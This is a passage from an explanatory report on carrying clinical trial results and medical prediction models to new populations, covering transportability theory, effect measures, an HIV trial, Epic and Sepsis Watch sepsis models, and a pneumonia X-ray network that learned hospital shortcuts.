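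E5's bridging study with a pharmacological endpoint fits this randomised version. Investigators measure the intermediate response locally and take the link between response and outcome from the foreign trial. Suppose that in the foreign trial, blood pressure falls substantially in 80% of patients on the drug and 10% on placebo. In both groups, 5% of patients with a substantial fall have a stroke, compared with 15% of the others. The stroke risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7% on the drug and 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 15% = 14% on placebo. If a bridging study finds that blood pressure falls substantially in only 50% of local patients on the drug and 10% on placebo, the predicted local stroke risks are 10% and 14%, so the drug would prevent 4 strokes per 100 patients instead of 7.

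This design needs far fewer patients. With 200 local patients on the drug, the 95% interval for the share who respond is about 7 points either side of 50%. That puts the predicted stroke risk within about 0.7 points of 10%, if the foreign trial was large enough to estimate the 5% and 15% precisely. Counting strokes directly in the same 200 patients would give a margin of about 4 points either side. To match the precision of the indirect estimate by counting strokes, investigators would need about 7,200 patients on the drug and would have to wait for the strokes to occur.

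Randomisation doesn't guarantee the third condition, because investigators randomise the drug and not the response to it. Stiff arteries, for example, might both weaken the response and cause strokes. If foreign patients responded poorly because of stiff arteries, but local ones do so because of a salty diet, the 15% risk will probably overstate the danger to local poor responders. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016) point out in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* that when such a hidden factor is present and the response is marked as differing between populations, no formula can recover the local effect at any sample size. The possibility of a hidden factor is a good reason for E5 to suggest such studies mainly for familiar classes of drug.

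### When no formula exists

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) identifies the smallest diagram in which transport is impossible. In it, the treatment affects the outcome, a hidden factor affects both, and a mark on the outcome shows that its mechanism may differ between the populations. The proof constructs two models that produce identical data but different treatment effects in the new population.

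In medical terms, half of all people have a hidden trait, and in ordinary care exactly those people take the drug. In the source population, patients recover if they have the trait or take the drug, but not both. In world A's target population, they recover if both or neither is true. In world B's target population, everybody recovers.

| Share of patients who recover | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
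| Source, ordinary care | 0% | 0% |
| Source trial, with or without the drug | 50% | 50% |
| Target, ordinary care | 100% | 100% |
| Target, if everyone took the drug | 50% | 100% |

The first three rows contain everything investigators can learn without an experiment in the target population. They are identical in the two worlds, so no analysis of them can reveal the fourth row. A tiny experiment in the target population could reveal it. If ten randomly chosen people in world A's target population took the drug, the chance that all ten would recover would be only 1 in 1,024.

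The example is contrived, but one such pair of worlds is enough to show that no formula exists. The 2013 paper also gives an algorithm that takes any selection diagram and either returns a valid formula or shows that there isn't one. If there isn't one, no adjustment will work, and the analyst must either collect local experimental data or make further assumptions.

New drugs are harder still, because nobody in the target population takes them before approval. Investigators therefore can't compare people there who take the drug with people who don't, which would otherwise be enough if there were no hidden factor. Whenever the outcome itself is marked as differing between populations, the regulator then needs a local trial or a further assumption. The unexplained lung disease in patients taking gefitinib in Japan is an example.

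A large enough local trial makes the foreign results unnecessary, but a small one that counts only final outcomes is usually too imprecise to support firm conclusions. Investigators with a limited budget should therefore use the local study to measure the variable marked as differing between the populations, if they can, and take the rest from the source trial.

### Which assumptions data can check

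Even with a sound source trial, reweighting depends on four assumptions:

| Assumption | Can investigators check it? |
|---|---|
| They have measured every effect modifier that differs between the populations | Not from the source trial and target records alone |
| Overlap: every kind of person in the target population also occurs in the source | Yes, for measured characteristics |
| The treatment is the same in both places | Partly, with blood tests and pharmacy records |
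| The outcome measure is the same in both places | Partly, by having the same specialists assess cases from both |

The last two can fail in practice. TOPCAT's Russian patients who hadn't taken their tablets did not receive the same treatment as the Americans. If Japanese doctors find more lung disease because they use more CT scans, the outcome measure differs too.

Investigators can examine overlap by looking at the weights. Reweighting is equivalent to counting each source patient as *w* people, where *w* is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the source population. In the heart attack example, each older patient counts as 0.6/0.2 = 3 people, and each younger one as 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Unequal weights waste information, and the usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². With the weights in this example, a trial of 1,000 patients has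 an effective sample size of 500.

If only 1% of the source patients had been older, each would count as 60 people and the effective sample size would be about 28. The result would depend almost entirely on ten older patients. With no older patients at all, the formula's first term can't be calculated. An analyst could fit a curve to the younger patients and extend it, but the answer would then depend on the shape of the curve they chose. A developer with only English test conversations has the same problem when forecasting failures in Hausa.

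*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (Yang, Gamalo and Fu, 2026) recommends checking for extreme weights and a small effective sample size. If either occurs, the analyst can exclude the patients responsible or narrow the target population. Narrowing is more honest, since the analyst admits that the trial provides no evidence about some people.

### Carrying an HIV trial to other patients

*Transporting survival of an HIV clinical trial to the external target populations* (Lee, Ghosh and Yang, 2022) applied these methods to ACTG 175, an American trial in patients at an intermediate stage of HIV infection. The paper compared 522 patients taking both zidovudine and didanosine with 532 taking zidovudine alone. The outcome was the share of patients who went two years without dying, developing AIDS or losing more than half of their CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys.

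Lee and colleagues' first target population was American patients at an early stage of infection. Their CD4 count averaged 546, compared with 351 in the trial, and 4% had injected drugs, compared with 13% in the trial. Lee and colleagues report that the second drug increased event-free survival by 13 points in the trial. For early-stage patients, they estimate a gain of 10 points with a flexible model and 7 points with models that assume proportional hazards, meaning a constant ratio between patients' event rates over time. A statistical test rejected that assumption for patients on both drugs, so the 10-point estimate is more credible. But the choice of model changed the estimate by 3 points, as much as moving from the trial to the new population did. Estimates that used weights alone were too uncertain to show any benefit.

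The reported gains don't quite fit the survival figures in the same paper. About 84% of trial patients on both drugs and 74% of those on one drug survived without an event, a gap of 10 points. For early-stage patients the figures are 93% and 84%, a gap of 9 points. The reported gain of 13 may be a relative increase, since 84 is about 13% more than 74, but Yang and colleagues, who include one of the original analysts, describe it as 13 percentage points. If the rounded survival figures are right, the benefit was nearly the same in both populations.

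The second target was HIV patients in Thailand, more than half of whom had CD4 counts of 200 or below, compared with 9% of the trial's patients. Lee and colleagues predict a larger gain there than in the trial, of about 16 to 17 points. They had published summaries of the Thai data but no individual records, so they simulated patients, assuming that characteristics were correlated as in the American trial. Overlap is also thin, because only about 93 people in the trial had such low counts. The third target, patients in southern Ethiopia, required the same kind of simulation, and the predicted gain was again larger than in the trial.

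These data can't show whether some unmeasured characteristic also changes the benefit. Yang and colleagues tried to estimate how much one might matter. Adjusting for the measured characteristics moved the early-stage estimate by about 3 points, so an unmeasured one of similar strength would put the true gain between 7 and 13 points. They base this benchmark on 680 replications of social science studies, in which unmeasured differences often had no more influence than measured ones. This is better than ignoring the problem, but it applies a finding about social science experiments to HIV drugs, which is no more guaranteed to work than the original transport was. Yang and colleagues sensibly class the ACTG 175 result as exploratory.

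### Does the difference or the ratio carry over?

In the heart attack example, the drug removes a third of the risk in younger and older patients alike. A doctor who knew this and the target population's average untreated risk of 20.4% could have multiplied that risk by two thirds to get 13.6%, and so found the correct benefit of 6.8 points without knowing anyone's age. Age is an effect modifier if we express the effect as a difference in risk, but not if we express it as a ratio. So the advice to measure every effect modifier is incomplete until the analyst has chosen how to express the effect.

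*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) favours risk differences. The average difference in a population is the average of the differences in its groups, weighted by their size, so an analyst needs to adjust only for characteristics that change the difference. The average ratio also depends on how much of the total risk each group contributes, so the analyst generally needs to adjust for characteristics that predict the outcome as well. This is a good argument if a drug's benefit is roughly constant in percentage points. But if the drug removes a third of everyone's risk, every characteristic that raises the risk also changes the difference, so using differences doesn't reduce the number of characteristics the analyst must adjust for.

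*Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (Chandler and Ishak, 2026) describes a further problem with odds ratios and hazard ratios for agencies that decide which drugs to fund. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Suppose a treatment multiplies everyone's odds of recovery by 4. In one group recovery rises from 20% to 50%, and in another from 50% to 80%. In a population made up equally of the two groups, it rises from 35% to 65%, which is an odds ratio of only 3.4. The overall ratio depends on the mix of patients even when the ratio is the same in every group. An agency can overlook this when it applies a trial's overall hazard ratio to its own patients.

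Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* that the choice of measure should depend on how the treatment works. They build on a rule that the biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed in 1958. Under this rule, researchers compare the chances of having the event (the risk ratio) when a treatment reduces the risk, and the chances of avoiding it (the survival ratio) when a treatment increases the risk.

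Their explanation is that unmeasured traits act as switches. Suppose a drug causes a dangerous allergic reaction in everyone with a certain trait, whose frequency is *b*. A treated person escapes the reaction only by lacking the trait and also escaping every other cause. If the trait is unrelated to the other causes, then

chance of escaping with drug = (chance of escaping without drug) × (1 − *b*)

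The survival ratio is therefore 1 − *b* in every population where the trait is equally common, even if the background risk differs. For a drug that prevents an event in everyone with some trait, the same reasoning gives a constant risk ratio. The argument also requires that a harmful drug never prevents the event and a protective one never causes it. Huitfeldt and colleagues acknowledge that these are strong assumptions. According to *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022), researchers in fields from entomology to philosophy have rediscovered the idea independently. This suggests that the idea is a natural way to think about causes, but it isn't evidence that many drugs satisfy the assumptions.

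The dispute with Pearl's school began because an ordinary selection diagram can't express this reasoning. Huitfeldt illustrated it with an imaginary trial of Russian roulette in Los Angeles, in which 17.5% of the players die, compared with 1% of the others. In New York, where nobody plays, 5% die over the same period. New Yorkers evidently have other health problems, so the diagram has to mark the outcome as differing between the cities, which rules out transport. But the result can be predicted from how a revolver works. One in six players shoots themselves, so if New Yorkers played, 5% + 95%/6 = 20.8% of them would die. On the forum LessWrong, carlos_cinelli summarised the critics' worry as being that selection diagrams might be "throwing the baby out with the bathwater".

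Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, reply that the diagram was too coarse. They divide the causes of death into poor health and bad luck with the gun, mark only poor health as differing between the populations, and add an equation stating that either cause is enough to kill. The 20.8% then follows from the model. If they drop the assumption that the game never saves anyone, they still get a range of 16.8 to 20.8%.

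They also show how a second trial can test the reasoning. Suppose 25% of players and 10% of non-players die in Chicago. Combined with the Los Angeles figures, these give two equations in two unknowns, and solving them shows that the game kills a sixth of those who would have lived and saves nobody. If only 5% of Chicago's non-players had died, the solution would include a probability of −1.03, which is impossible, so at least one assumption would have to be false.

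Huitfeldt is right that the plain diagrams cannot represent a useful kind of knowledge. Cinelli and Pearl's remedy of writing that knowledge down is sound, because an analyst who simply assumes a stable ratio can't tell when it will fail. The remedy is hard to apply to most drugs, since nobody understands how they work as well as we understand how a revolver works.

Cinelli and Pearl tested the method on three real trials of vitamin A supplements for children. In Aceh, Indonesia, 10.6 of every 1,000 children died without the supplement and 7.8 with it. In West Java 45.9 of every 1,000 died without it. Assuming that vitamin A saves a fixed share of the children who would otherwise die, and kills none, they used the Aceh trial to predict about 33 deaths per 1,000 with the supplement in West Java. The trial there found 32. Repeating the prediction with each measure, for both roulette and vitamin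 A, shows how much the choice matters:

| Measure carried over | Roulette deaths in New York | Deaths per 1,000 in West Java with vitamin A |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 21.5% | 43.0 |
| Risk ratio | 87.5% | 33.5 |
| Survival ratio | 20.8% | 43.1 |
| Odds ratio | 52.5% | 33.9 |
| Correct or observed value | 20.8% | 32.2 |

Sheps's rule picks the best measure in both columns. The odds ratio does nearly as well for vitamin A, because odds and risks are almost equal when deaths are rare, but it is badly wrong for roulette.

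To predict deaths in the third trial, in the Sarlahi district of Nepal, Cinelli and Pearl combined the results of the two Indonesian trials and no longer needed to assume that vitamin A never kills. They predicted about 11 deaths per 1,000 with the supplement (95% interval 9 to 13). The trial found 10.5 with the supplement and 14.8 without it.

These results are encouraging, but the test was not severe. The interval for West Java ran from 25 to 44 deaths per 1,000, so the close match to 32 was partly luck. All three trials had also reported decades earlier, so the predictions were not blind. Cinelli and Pearl advise caution in places where most children die from causes other than measles or diarrhoea. If vitamin A prevents 30% of deaths from infections and none from accidents, it will prevent only 15% of all deaths where accidents cause half of them. The risk ratio would then be 0.85 instead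 of about 0.7, and an analyst who knew only the overall death rate would not know to expect the change.

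## Sepsis prediction models moved between hospitals

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals use software that repeatedly scores each patient's risk. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals commonly install these models without testing them on their own patients. But researchers have tested a few of the products at many sites, so sepsis is one of the best-documented cases of clinical AI moving to new populations.

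### The first Epic model at Michigan

Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, built its first sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic told its customers that the model had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

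Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 of their own patients in 2018 and 2019, and found an AUROC of 0.63. The hospital treated a score of 6 or more as an alert, and 6,971 stays (18%) reached it. Only 843 of those stays involved sepsis, so doctors would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 cases, 67% of the total. Alerts are most useful when doctors haven't already started treatment, but the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

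Epic's sepsis model performed worse at two county emergency departments in Texas in 2023. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases across 145,885 encounters, and that 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes.

### What counts as sepsis

Epic had identified sepsis from hospital bills and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals bill differently, and a case that nobody recognised doesn't appear on a bill. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he attributes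 the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to Epic's definition of sepsis, which was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much a definition can matter. They tested the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. They compared the same scores for the same patients with three standard definitions:

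| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | Alerts that were correct, at a balanced cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality to Medicare | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The AUROC varies by 0.09 even when the patients and the model stay the same. Michigan's result was 0.13 below the bottom of Epic's range, so a different definition could plausibly explain much of the gap.

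The definition of sepsis also sets the time from which researchers measure a warning. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The model at Mass General Brigham typically gave its warning 3.4 hours before patients met that definition, which may be later than an attentive doctor would have acted. However, clinicians who know they are reading about possible sepsis probably suspect it sooner than those on a busy ward.

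### Doctors' suspicions as inputs

A patient's record depends partly on what doctors already suspect. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures, antibiotics and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues are short of oxygen. Epic's first model used antibiotics as an input, so it could predict sepsis partly by detecting that a doctor had started to treat it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also removed every score that came after the first relevant treatment or test order. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a test or treatment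 before the patient met the definition, so the 0.47 figure best describes how much the model could add to what they already suspected.

Part of the last drop occurs because records contain less information earlier in a stay. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15. By this rough comparison, more than half of Epic's drop comes from having to predict earlier, and the rest from its reliance on what doctors had done.

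That reliance makes a model hard to move between hospitals. If doctors in one hospital order lactate tests only when they suspect sepsis, an order is strong evidence of that suspicion. If another hospital tests everyone with a fever, an order is much weaker evidence. E5 would class this difference in testing practice as an extrinsic factor, and it could make the predictions less accurate even if the two hospitals had identical patients.

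In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review reported Epic's statement that organisations using the model in different workflows had reported benefits for patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests better outcomes. It found 44% lower odds of death in hospital from sepsis after one organisation introduced alerts based on the model. But its investigators identified sepsis from billing codes and only compared the periods before and after the alerts were introduced. If staff became more alert to sepsis and started recording milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases would fall even if no lives were saved.

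### Hospitals with sicker patients

Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The first Epic model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. A likely reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illness in very sick patients.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the sepsis rate and AUROC for each of nine hospitals. At the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56. At the other seven, between 4.0 and 8.2% had sepsis and the AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.72. The correlation between the sepsis rate and the AUROC is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals, but it weakens to about −0.2 without the two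 with the highest rates. Something else those two hospitals had in common, such as many cancer patients, may explain their low AUROCs, so a hospital shouldn't rely on its sepsis rate alone to predict how well the model will perform there.

The effect of patient mix is clearer within a single health system. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. It is easier to rank septic patients above the others in the emergency department, where some have only a sprained ankle, than in intensive care, where nearly all have abnormal results.

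The headline AUROC of 0.89 depends heavily on who is in the sample. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, which is the more relevant figure for a hospital that wants to monitor its inpatients.

*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern among individual measurements at another hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the recorded variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Different patient numbers in the two departments may explain some of this gap, because a weak association is easier to detect in a larger sample.

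### Where to set the alert threshold

Epic responded to the 2021 Michigan study by arguing that the hospital had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. This is true, but the hospital's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. With a higher threshold, the model would also have missed more than the 67% of cases it missed at 6. Its AUROC would still have been 0.63, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

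Still, a threshold that suits one hospital can be a poor choice for another. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of the model in four health systems and found the threshold at which it caught 60% of each system's sepsis cases. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many cases that a threshold of 14 would have caught. As with the test for ovarian tumours, a smaller share of alerts will be correct where the condition is rarer, even if the model works equally well.

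### The current Epic model

Patel and colleagues' meta-analysis covers 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, with 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. Only three of the studies concern sepsis, and their pooled result applies to the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Across 922,754 hospital stays, the pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70), below the range Epic had reported.

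The evidence is less varied than those totals suggest. Nine of the 11 sepsis sites come from the nine-hospital study, and the other two are the same Michigan hospital studied over overlapping periods, so the pooled analysis probably counts many stays twice. The interval is also for the average AUROC across hospitals. Based on the spread among the 11 results, a new hospital could expect an AUROC from about 0.50 to 0.79. That range is more useful than the average to a hospital deciding whether to install the model.

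An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget, for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the review mostly covered first-generation models. The spokesperson pointed instead to an independent validation of the current sepsis model in four health systems, which is the study by Wong and colleagues. The current model combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can fit it to its own past patients. All four systems had done so before the test, which covered 227,091 encounters:

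| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were correct at that score | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

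The last column matters because Epic considers scores from the first hour unreliable until a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this left 70% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of those, or about 42% of all cases.

The new version was better than the old one at every site. But the old version's AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84 in this study, much higher than in most earlier tests, probably because these samples included many emergency patients who went home. Comparing the new figures with the meta-analysis's 0.65 would therefore exaggerate the improvement.

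The new version also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss of performance before doctors recognised sepsis. But their AUROC for Sepsis-3 drops from 0.89 to 0.75 when they use only scores from before the first lactate order, so the new version may still depend on doctors' suspicions at some hospitals.

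It isn't clear how much the local fitting helps. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the current model without local fitting at three Boston-area hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.86, well within the range of the four fitted versions. To measure the benefit of fitting, a hospital would have to run both versions on the same patients, which none of these studies did.

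Tuttle and colleagues also question the usual way of calculating the AUROC, which uses each patient's highest score. Patients with sepsis typically stayed almost seven days, but those without it stayed only about five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. When the researchers instead judged each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62. There were about 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six by the usual method. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct alerts.

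### Sepsis Watch at a community health system

A model can also keep its accuracy in a new health system. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* describes how Duke University developed Sepsis Watch using data from 2014 and 2015 admissions to one academic hospital. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the model on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community health system. Its AUROC at the four sites was between 0.906 and 0.960.

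The patients, the type of hospital and the years had all changed, so the test is good evidence that sepsis models can still work when moved to another hospital. But it took place in emergency departments, where sepsis is easiest to identify. Epic's fitted model had AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.92 at two of its four sites, so some of Sepsis Watch's advantage may come from the setting.

Even at Summa Health, most alerts would be false. Precision, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, averaged 18 to 25% across the possible thresholds. AUROC can still be high because sepsis is rare, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the many patients without it can produce more false alerts than correct ones.

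### Recalibration, refitting and a drug's dose

Besides changing the threshold, hospitals can recalibrate or refit a model. Recalibration corrects the predicted risks but keeps the order in which the model ranks patients. Refitting re-estimates the weight of each input from local data, which can change that order.

Here is an invented model with two inputs, low blood pressure and whether a doctor has ordered a lactate test:

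| Patient has | Predicted risk | Actual risk in hospital B | Actual risk in hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Low blood pressure only | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Lactate order only | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Both | 40% | 20% | 20% |

In hospital B, every risk is half the prediction, so halving the predictions fixes the model.

Hospital C orders lactate tests whether or not doctors suspect sepsis, so an order there is no evidence of it. Recalibration can't help, because it doesn't change the model's ranking, which puts patients with only a lactate order above those with only low blood pressure, who have ten times the risk. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients, 56 of them with sepsis. Of the 1,000, 400 have neither feature, 100 have only low blood pressure, 400 have only a lactate order and 100 have both. An alert at a predicted risk of 20% flags the 500 patients with a lactate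 order and catches 28 cases, no better than picking half the patients at random. A refitted model would give no weight to the lactate order, flag the 200 patients with low blood pressure and catch 40 cases.

Recalibrating a model is like changing a drug's dose after a bridging study. Japan approved rivaroxaban at 15 mg instead of 20 mg and could still use the foreign evidence that the drug works. A hospital that recalibrates a model or moves its threshold likewise relies on the developer's evidence that the model ranks patients well. Refitting is closer to changing the drug itself. The new model may flag different patients, so tests of the old one are weaker evidence about it. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using Epic's current model, and they may be running dozens of different models under the same name.

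Refitting also needs far more data. If 3% of patients have sepsis, 3,000 stays include about 90 cases, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about a fifth. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for local fitting. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study together had 11,215 encounters in five and a half months, so each would need nearly three years to collect that many. They can pool their data with larger hospitals, but the fitted model will then mostly reflect the larger hospitals' patients. Small regions in multi-regional drug trials have the same difficulty.

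A refitted model also learns from local doctors' mistakes. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If they tend to overlook sepsis in some group of patients, the model will learn to give that group low scores. Once a hospital starts using alerts, they influence whom doctors test and treat, which affects the data for the next refit. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020) acknowledged this as an unsolved problem for Sepsis Watch.

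Refitting also doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities. Mass General Brigham fitted Epic's model on about 250,000 encounters, but the model's scores, read as probabilities, still differed from the observed risk by an average of 5 percentage points, a large error when only 2.9% of encounters involve sepsis. Epic doesn't present the scores as probabilities, so a hospital that wants probabilities would also need to recalibrate the scores.

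### Schizophrenia models in new trials

Messy hospital records can't explain every failure. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how patients with schizophrenia would fare on treatment. Their data came from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs, in which investigators had recorded symptoms far more uniformly than hospitals do. The models were accurate within the trial they were trained on but no better than chance in the others. Training on four trials and predicting outcomes in the fifth didn't help.

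Each trial included many sites in several countries, so a varied source population was not enough to make the predictions hold in other trials. However, the five trials had only about 1,500 patients altogether, which is few for machine learning, and larger samples might have revealed weaker patterns that hold across trials. The result is therefore a stronger reason to distrust a model tested in a single trial than to conclude that no model can predict who will respond to treatment.

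Later work on depression was more encouraging. Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, deliberately used few inputs and collected them in the same way everywhere. Their model estimated the severity of depressive symptoms from five measures, including personality traits and day-to-day functioning. In nine other groups of patients and volunteers, its estimates correlated with actual severity at 0.60 on average. But the model estimated symptoms that people already had, which is much easier than predicting how they will respond to a drug.

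## Image-reading systems in new clinics and countries

An X-ray contains traces of the machine and the staff that produced it, and a neural network can learn from those as readily as from the patient's lungs. X-rays may therefore be no easier to use across hospitals than medical records, even though they don't depend on what a doctor chose to write down.

### A pneumonia detector that could recognise the hospital

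Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885) on images from a third system, in Indiana.

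To find out why, the researchers trained another network to identify the hospital system an image came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image.

Knowing which hospital an image came from helps a lot in guessing whether it shows pneumonia. About 92% of the pneumonia images in the test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH one would rank a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia in 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74%, of pairs. In about another 25%, both images come from the same system, and a random guess is right half the time. The rule's AUROC is therefore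 about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

Developers usually test a network on a random sample of their own images held out from training. Such a test can't reveal this shortcut, because the test images come from the same hospitals in the same proportions, so the shortcut works on them too.

Scoring each hospital separately shows how well the network reads lungs, because knowing the hospital doesn't help it rank patients within that hospital. The AUROC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The network's 0.815 in Indiana was about the same as its Mount Sinai score, so by this standard it did not get worse there, and the earlier 0.931 was misleading.

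In a second experiment, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall and only the split between hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate in the training images | AUROC, same two systems | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital an image came from was a stronger clue to whether the patient had pneumonia, the network did better on images from the hospitals it was trained on and seemed to do worse on images from Indiana. The drop in Indiana is less certain than the improvement at the training hospitals, because the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases.

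A developer can score groups separately only if they know which groups matter. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish ward patients from emergency patients every time. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

Some shortcuts survive external validation. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. It would do well in any hospital that treats collapsed lungs but miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar weakness because it used antibiotics as an input.

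Researchers can train a network to ignore a shortcut they know about. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this for the direction of the X-ray beam, which often differs between bedridden patients and those who can stand. The resulting network was more accurate at an outside hospital. But accuracy can also fall without a change of hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability of a deep learning model* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a COVID-19 detector on two sets of X-rays from one institution. Its AUROC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which dated from almost a year later. That drop alone doesn't show that the model used a shortcut, since the patients and the disease were also changing.

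### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A system that reads images well can still fail if a clinic can't give it images it will accept. Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye, can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand's health ministry wants to screen 60% of the country's roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes every year, but the country has only about 200 retina specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes, and specialists read the photographs later. Google developed a system that could grade the photographs immediately.

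The system had done well on Thai patients before it reached the clinics. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. All of these images were clear enough to grade, so the comparison could not show what would happen to patients whose photographs were too unclear to grade.

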